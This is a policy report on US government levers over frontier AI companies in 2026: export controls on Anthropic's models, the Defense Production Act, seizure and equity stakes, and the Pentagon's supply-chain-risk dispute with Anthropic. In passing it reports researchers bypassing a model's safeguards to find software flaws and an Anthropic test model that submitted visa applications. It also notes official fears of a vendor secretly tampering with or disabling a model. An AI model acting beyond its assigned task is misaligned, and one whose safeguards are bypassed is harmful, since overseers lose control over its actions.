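On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. A few days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Riley (2026) reported in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the task force. The vice chairs are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Under the charter, they are to plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture".

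The task force adopted this charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day countdown (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It should therefore finish its work by about 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on AI's risks to computer security, its biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models.

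The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and Michael is to build a system for companies to report hacks and other failures. The first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force was also meant to build on an accord that AI executives signed in September, which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) describes as a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

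So far this is only a demand for information. The task force could matter more, because Clayton has promised to recommend how agencies can make better use of their existing powers, some of which are considerable.

### Eighteen days of export controls

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the country. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is informed" letter. It has often sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

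Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. An export law had therefore given the government a veto over a domestic release. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it affected who could work on the models too.

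The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. This is the company's own account, but it points to a weakness in export licensing. An American licence requirement can keep foreigners from using Anthropic's model, but it doesn't restrict a Chinese model with similar abilities.

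The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against helping military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. But Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled item, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

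An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process the law sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). A Commerce official later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required (S&P Global (2026)).

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, before the lawsuit had resolved much. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on procedures for future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also offered early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work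 beside government testers, and computing power for their research.

This may be the clearest American example of soft nationalization so far. The controls lasted only 18 days, but they led to commitments about future models. That same month, the government got OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers by asking, without sending a letter. After Fable 5, a company deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme of 2 June has to consider what could happen if it refuses.

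But the government could not use the controls to make Anthropic build or hand over anything. The controls also cut off American users, and the harm would have grown the longer they lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to settle quickly. A company with less to lose from a long dispute might have waited for a judge to rule.

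### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress passed it for the Korean War with seven parts, some of which have since lapsed (Levin, 2025).

| Title | What it allows or allowed | What it could mean for a frontier AI company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Putting defence orders first, compelling companies to accept contracts, allocating materials and services | The government goes to the front of the queue, and perhaps sets the terms of use | Needs regular renewal |
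| II | Requisitioning property | The government takes computers or model weights | Lapsed in June 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and other support to expand supply | Public money for chips, power or data centres | Needs regular renewal |
| IV and V | Controlling wages and prices, settling labour disputes | A cap on what the company charges or pays | Lapsed in April 1953 |
| VI | Controlling consumer and property credit | Very little | Lapsed in June 1953 |
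| VII | Collecting information, reviewing foreign investment, general rules | Reports on training runs, conditions on foreign shareholders | Mostly needs renewal, but the investment review is permanent |

The need for Congress to keep renewing the Defense Production Act seriously limits the government's power under it. Most of the act lapsed in October 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority contracts until Congress revived it, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains. Congress then extended the act to 30 September 2026, and by August it was considering a longer renewal, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes.

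Most of the legal argument about AI concerns Title I of the Defense Production Act. The government's power under Title I to put defence orders first is well established, and would let the Pentagon use a busy model before other customers. Its power to compel contracts is much less certain, because presidents have hardly used it since the 1950s. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined Title I after the Pentagon threatened to use the act in its contract dispute with Anthropic. The main legal question is whether the government is asking for a product the company already sells or a new one.

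If a company sells a model on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance, the government could argue that removing the condition changes the terms of sale but not the product. It could add that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The company could answer that the condition is part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favours the government.

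An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Courts haven't settled whether training a model is a form of expression, but if they decide it is, forcing a company to remove safeguards might also violate its freedom of speech.

In principle, the government could use Title I to ration AI chips, as it rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War. This would largely determine which company trained the next large model. The president would first have to find that chips were scarce, that defence needed them, and that the military could not get enough by other means without real hardship for civilian buyers.

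Title VII gives the government much milder powers. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report on large training runs and safety tests. Republicans complained that even this was overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Emergency powers and secret inventions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He might be able to use it to cut off an AI company's foreign customers or freeze a foreign investor's shares, such as the large stake that SoftBank of Japan holds in OpenAI. But he can't normally keep the property he freezes, and the act gives him little power over an American company's business with Americans.

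The act also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a company could argue that a chatbot's answers qualify. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Early in 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs, so courts would probably be sceptical of an ambitious use of it against AI companies.

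Secrecy orders give the government a narrower power. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it forbid patent applicants to disclose an invention if disclosure could harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force, and inventors can claim compensation. An order could stop an AI company from disclosing a new training method, but only if the company had tried to patent it, and companies mostly protect their best methods and model weights as trade secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret automatically, but Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

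### A power to stop training

None of these laws gives the government a straightforward way to stop a company from training a dangerous model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block risky training. His plan would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

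The 90-day wait could matter a great deal. A company that produces a much stronger model every six months, using each one to build the next, would produce six generations in three years. If it could do nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would take nine months and it would produce only four. In practice it could use the time for testing and for building data centres, so the delay would be smaller. Even a smaller delay could matter, since China's best models are only months behind. Clayton has already rejected a slowdown because he thinks the risk of not being first is high.

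David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March and still advises the task force, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). He meant that the rules would help established companies keep out competitors. Compulsory testing does cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, but the rules could exempt companies below a threshold of computing power or revenue, as New York's law does. Amodei's own company would also be among the first the government could stop.

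Congress would have to grant any such power, and the Democrats will take control of it in January 2027 after winning both houses in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* predicts that AI will be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's consent, so the companies and the Commerce Department may soon have to explain decisions like the one on Fable 5.

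According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but a new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump said in September that regulation could put AI companies out of business. The Democrats' best chance may be to attach AI rules to a bill he wants, such as the annual defence bill, which is how Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in December 2025.

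### Seizing a company

The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", which usually means the market price. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, nearly as much as the country spends on defence in a year. The government could not easily lower the price by restricting the company's models first, because courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking. It would also have to pay if it took only the model weights, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property.

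A seizure can also make the government responsible for losses. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had seized in 1943. The losses came from a wage increase the government had ordered. The owners of an AI company that was spending heavily on data centres would probably make similar claims.

A president who wanted to take control without asking Congress would have to deal with the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay and run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

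No law authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947 when it wrote new rules for strikes. Two laws, including Title II of the Defense Production Act, let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. Its lawyers had called the Title II procedure too slow.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than the main one. Jackson thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against what Congress wanted. If a president seized OpenAI by executive order, his power to do so would at best be uncertain. If Congress had recently debated and refused to grant such a power, he would probably lose in court.

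One seizure law from that period survives, the Selective Service Act of 1948. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to supply them, the president can take over its plant and pay fair compensation. Congress had factories and mines in mind, and nobody has tested whether a model running in a data centre is an "article". The law would fit a military version of a model better than a public one.

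*Youngstown* protects companies from a president acting alone, but not from Congress, which could authorize a takeover within days if it were frightened enough. Court protection can also come too late. In the steel case, the final ruling came 55 days after the seizure, and the government could still return the mills. Officials who seized an AI company could copy its weights in much less time, and a judge who later returned the company could not be sure that every copy had been deleted.

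### From Intel to OpenAI

The Trump administration has preferred to take a stake in a company with its consent. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money Intel was already due. Trump has since said that the stake made the government about $60 billion. But the government has hardly any say in how Intel makes chips, because it got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

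Altman's reported idea of a 5% government stake in each leading AI company would extend this approach to AI. According to Moon, the shares would go to US sovereign funds, which are government-owned investment funds. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

Trump told *TIME* in an interview on 28 September that he would not nationalize the frontier AI companies. When asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had with Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." The two answers are consistent, but they don't amount to a plan. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported them on 1 October.

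The 50% stake that Senator Sanders wants would cost the other owners much more than a 5% stake. If a company issued new shares to give the government 50%, it would have to create as many as already existed, halving every other owner's percentage of the company. A 5% stake would reduce that percentage by only a twentieth. At Anthropic's May valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $48 billion and a 50% stake $483 billion.

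### What a shareholding would decide

The votes that come with a stake depend on the company's rules and on how many other shareholders vote.

| Arrangement | Votes from a 5% stake | Votes from a 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share, and everyone votes | 5% | 50% |
| One vote per share, but only half of the other shares vote | 9.5% | 67% |
| Founders own 10% of the shares with ten votes each, and everyone votes | 2.6% | 26% |
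| The government's shares carry no votes | 0% | 0% |

A 5% holder can decide a vote only when the other owners are almost evenly split, with between 45% and 50% of all votes already in favour. A 50% holder can block anything that needs a majority, but it needs one more vote to pass anything. In practice, some shareholders never vote, so half the shares would usually be enough to choose the board.

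The third row comes from arithmetic. If a company has 100 shares, and the founders hold ten that carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one vote each, there are 190 votes in total, and 50 ordinary shares carry only 50 of them. Google's parent company has a similar structure, which gives its two founders about half the votes with a much smaller part of the shares.

The US government could own half of OpenAI or Anthropic without choosing most of its directors, unless the company's rules changed. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the whole board, although it held about a quarter of the company after a reorganization in 2025. Anthropic gave a trust special shares that let it elect a majority of the directors but give it no claim on the profits.

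Special rights could therefore matter far more than the size of a stake. The US government already has a golden share in U.S. Steel, which it obtained in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. This one share brings no profits, but the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or shift production abroad, and it faces limits on closing plants. The administration reportedly used the share that September to keep an Illinois mill running.

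A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of a model, the transfer of its weights abroad or the sale of the company, without relying on a disputed reading of export law. But the government could not use a veto to order a military version of a model or to make researchers work on defence. For that it would need a contract, a compulsory order or control of the board.

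The government got its share in U.S. Steel through its power to review foreign investment, which is the part of the Defense Production Act that never expires. It might be able to demand something similar when a foreign fund wants a large stake in an AI company. This is speculative, since small investments without special rights often aren't reviewed, but AI companies need a lot of capital and much of it is abroad.

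### Should the public own AI companies?

Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. A takeover at that point would answer the objection about price, and it would keep useful models running for hospitals and schools even if the models could never earn back what investors had spent. But Schneier warned that Senator Sanders's fund would tie the public interest to the companies' profits, and any public stake does the same.

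This conflict of interest could be large. Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI, which was worth $1 trillion, and restricted Anthropic's best model. If the restriction raised OpenAI's value by 2%, the government's stake would gain $1 billion. Officials might ignore the money, but Anthropic would have good reason to doubt that they had. Equal stakes in every leading company would reduce this problem, but the government would then profit from protecting all of them against newcomers and strict safety rules.

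The events of 2026 partly support opponents of government ownership such as Thierer. Londoño feared that officials would use vague powers against a company they disliked. An owner's powers are vaguer than a regulator's, since an owner can replace the managers without giving a reason. The White House has also said it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", which is hard to reconcile with the government owning a tenth of Intel.

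But opponents of ownership still have to explain who should make the decisions that affect everyone. Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture applies to rules that companies help to write, but letting companies write their own rules doesn't remove their influence. A government could also build its own models as a public alternative, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders have proposed. It would hold every decision right over those models without taking any from the companies, although it would probably have to accept weaker models or spend far more than it does now.

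### An allied project or open investment

National and private ownership both leave other countries with very little say. Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat, the organization that ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, as a model for an international AGI project. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 and divided the votes according to each country's investment. The United States, represented by a private company called Comsat, began with about 61%. Half of Comsat's shares went to communications companies such as AT&T and half to the public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

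An AI project along these lines would give allies a share of the profits and a minority of the votes. The United States would share the cost but keep control, and the companies could remain in private hands as contractors or shareholders. However, Comsat was a new company with no competitors, and Congress wrote its rules before it had any investors to object. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete fiercely with each other and have shareholders whose stakes are worth trillions of dollars. Allies would also want to know whether Washington could cut them off. After Fable 5, some European lawmakers called that power a "kill switch".

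Under Bostrom's open global investment model, investors around the world could buy shares in private AI companies. This would require less of everyone and would spread the profits more widely than they are now, but only among those who could afford to invest. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, a country that bought $10 billion of shares would own about 1% of the company and have almost no influence over what it trained or released.

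The president can also block a foreign investment that threatens national security, and would most likely do so if a foreign government wanted enough shares to have significant influence over the company. Bostrom's foreign investors could receive dividends under current US law, but the US government could still decide how much control their shares gave them.

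## The military as customer: defence contracts with AI companies

The US government imposed the Fable 5 controls as a regulator, but it can also pressure an AI company as a customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to allow two uses, the government tried to stop every defence contractor from doing business with the company. Judges have since disagreed about how much of this was legal.

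### How buyers and sellers gain power

The Pentagon can use a contract to demand the right to use a model as it likes, and a company that refuses loses the sale. This threat is weak against a company with mostly civilian customers, as it was against the chipmakers of the 1980s, but the government can strengthen it by excluding the company from all future defence work, including work as a supplier to other contractors. It can also press those contractors to stop doing business with the company altogether. That could hurt even a company that sells almost nothing to the military, because frontier AI companies rent computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all defence contractors.

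A seller that is hard to replace also has power over its customer, as SpaceX does over NASA. AI companies are hard to replace in classified military work because a new model has to pass security tests and work with existing software, and the company needs clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months to get. But a military that has a copy of a model on its own systems can keep using it without the seller's help. That copy will be out of date within months, so the seller's power comes mostly from supplying the next model.

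### From Project Maven to the contracts of 2025

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to find people and vehicles in drone video, with Google as one of the suppliers. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen later resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, which was worth at least $9 million. Its parent company had revenue of $137 billion that year, so Google gave up almost nothing financially by refusing. Some officials complained, but the Pentagon did not punish Google. It found other suppliers, and Palantir eventually became the main one.

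Palantir's Maven system now combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The military said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

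Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike. A supplier may be unable to tell whether a customer is using its product in ways the contract forbids.

AI companies returned to defence work gradually. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Anthropic began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. By mid-2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

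These agreements were small relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it could bring in about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the company's annual revenue at its February 2026 rate of about $14 billion. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, that would be about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and 0.05% of the revenue of Google's parent. Palantir's 2025 agreement with the army is much larger relative to its revenue. It allows up to $10 billion of purchases over ten years, an average of up to $1 billion a year, which is more than a fifth of Palantir's 2025 revenue.

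### Anthropic's two exclusions

The most detailed account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's order of 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic already let military customers use Claude for offensive hacking, among other things. It agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human approval.

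Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he thought a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. For example, an agency can lawfully buy many separate records about people, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of almost everyone.

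Both exclusions were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI. He met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either formally declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

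Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal included protections against the same two uses, but Amodei dismissed them in a leaked memo as "safety theater".

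Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, had written the day before. The department's rules required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence office. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### What the threat was worth

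More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times what its Pentagon agreement could bring in each year. Anthropic made this estimate while suing for relief, but even a much smaller loss would have outweighed the contract.

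Read literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting computers to Anthropic while they sold to the Pentagon, which could have done even more damage. The government's lawyers later admitted that no law allowed such an order.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated it under two laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation under the first law. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and officials could still change suppliers in the ordinary way.

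Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under the second law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military gets AI during a war.

### Two laws and two rulings

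On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every point. The first law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms was nothing like sabotage. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

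Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government did not dispute this, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin answered that many other technology suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tested every new version before using it.

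The second designation was still in force, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority decided that the law does not require bad motives. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military could not rely forever on old versions "trapped in amber".

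Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had raised this problem at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". Testing the current version is therefore weak evidence of how the next one will behave. But this argument applies to every AI supplier, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term.

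Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the 2018 law for deliberate and deceptive attacks, since the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly criticized the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

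The two rulings can both be right about the designations, because the 2018 law defines risk more broadly than the older law. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

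Lin's explanation is more convincing for the orders of 27 February, which went much further than a contract dispute could justify. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion, because Hegseth had demanded the same term from every AI supplier in January. But it is still hard to explain why the Pentagon needed a formal security finding when it could simply have stopped buying Claude.

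| Government action | What it would do | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | End all federal use of Anthropic's products | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | End all their business with Anthropic, even civilian business | Blocked by Lin; the government admits it had no legal basis |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Exclude Anthropic from sensitive military systems | Set aside by Lin |
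| Designation under the 2018 law | Exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | In force |
| Order under the Defense Production Act | Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its two exclusions | Threatened but never issued |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, was among those who supported the request. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed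 rulings that had favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Even the surviving designation may drive away Anthropic customers whom it doesn't legally cover. It applies to contractors' work for the Pentagon, not to their other business. But *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360 after the September ruling, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor may find that simpler than proving that no employee has used Claude on a defence project.

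### Can a company be both essential and a risk?

Lin noticed a contradiction in Hegseth's ultimatum, since using the Defense Production Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while designating it a supply chain risk would treat it as a threat. She also noted that Michael kept negotiating after calling the company hostile. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use the model. Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage.

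A product can be essential and its supplier risky at the same time. If an army could get a vital metal from only one mine, whose owner kept threatening to close it, the army would have good reason to compel deliveries while it looked for another. The six months Trump allowed for replacing Claude would make sense on this view.

But this defence works only if the danger is that the supplier will refuse to deliver. Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models. Forcing a hostile company to keep supplying its models would make that danger worse, since the company would have more reason to sabotage them and the Pentagon would still be using them. Lin's criticism of the sabotage claim is therefore convincing.

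The D.C. Circuit largely avoided the contradiction by treating Anthropic's restrictions as the risk, regardless of its motives. If the restrictions were the risk, Michael had reason to keep negotiating, because a new contract might remove it. But the government's lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon worried about hidden changes to Claude regardless of what its contract with Anthropic allowed. If so, a new contract would not have removed the risk, and it's unclear why Michael was so close to a deal.

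### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

A good reason for the government to make military decisions is that voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon also has practical reasons to object to a supplier's restrictions, since it buys from thousands of companies and officers can't check each one's ethical policy before an operation.

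Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander who had to do that during an attack would depend on a private company for permission. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, denied under oath that the company had wanted any role in approving operations. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reports that she said the company had offered a contract clause disclaiming any right to veto lawful military decisions. That clause would not have settled the matter, because the two exclusions would still have forbidden some lawful uses.

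Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a secret operation, which press reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody showed that the company had tried to stop it. But the question understandably worried officers who relied on the model. The majority judges shared their concern, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes them on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly restricted AI could shut down and ruin an operation.

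Anthropic's argument depends on the difference between deciding what the military may do and deciding what to sell it. The company's terms did not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with another company's model. A supplier may also know better than its customer what a product can safely do. And a use can count as "lawful" without Congress having approved it, because the law barely addresses many uses of AI and government lawyers often decide in secret what it allows.

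A company's refusal to sell to the military is harder to defend when there are few suppliers. If every frontier AI company refused to sell models for autonomous weapons, they would in effect have made military policy. Elected politicians would then have a better case for overruling them, preferably through a law debated in Congress.

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggested. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supported the Pentagon but accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Lin supported Anthropic but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. If the Pentagon and Anthropic had simply parted after the deadline, they would have had little to argue about in court.

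The Pentagon also gets Claude through other contractors, so it could stop buying from Anthropic and still face the same restrictions in a system it bought from Palantir. That is a good reason to ban Claude from those systems, but it doesn't justify telling a contractor to stop using Claude in its civilian business or punishing Anthropic for explaining its position to newspapers. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

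The trade association CCIA supported Anthropic in court. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the September ruling made defence work riskier for commercial technology companies. That could leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers, which would give the remaining ones more power over it.

### Punishing a company and directing it

The dispute supports one premise of the strategic-value argument, that governments will want to control powerful AI and not just have access to it. The Pentagon could already use Claude for nearly everything it wanted and, by Anthropic's account, had never complained about the model's performance. It still refused to let a supplier veto two uses. But Hegseth wanted control only over the military's own use of Claude, not over which models Anthropic trained or what it sold to the public.

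The government could punish Anthropic quickly. Two social media posts by Trump and Hegseth were enough to frighten its customers, while the courts took six months to rule on the measures in full. Judging by its valuation in May, the company seems to have survived well. But Lin warned against reading much into its success after March, because her injunction was already protecting it by then. Nobody knows how it would have done under the full set of measures.

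The government has been much less successful at directing Anthropic. By December 2026, the company had not publicly agreed to drop either exclusion. No judge had ordered it to supply a different model, and the designation could not force it to, because it only lets the Pentagon refuse a product. To compel Anthropic, Hegseth would have needed the Defense Production Act, which he threatened to use but didn't. He may have doubted that using it this way would survive in court, or decided he did not need it once OpenAI was willing to sell.

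Punishing one company can still help the government direct the others. A competitor that saw what happened to Anthropic may accept the Pentagon's terms without being threatened. Each contract that allows all lawful uses counts as soft nationalization, even under the strict definition. The Pentagon may therefore get most of the control it wanted over military uses of AI without winning its argument with Anthropic.

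Punishing a company by excluding it works only while the government has other suppliers. The government could do without Claude partly because OpenAI was ready to replace it, but it kept seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model while its lawyers defended the ban on the company. When a company has a model that nobody else can match, excluding it hurts the government too.

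## State control of AI companies in China

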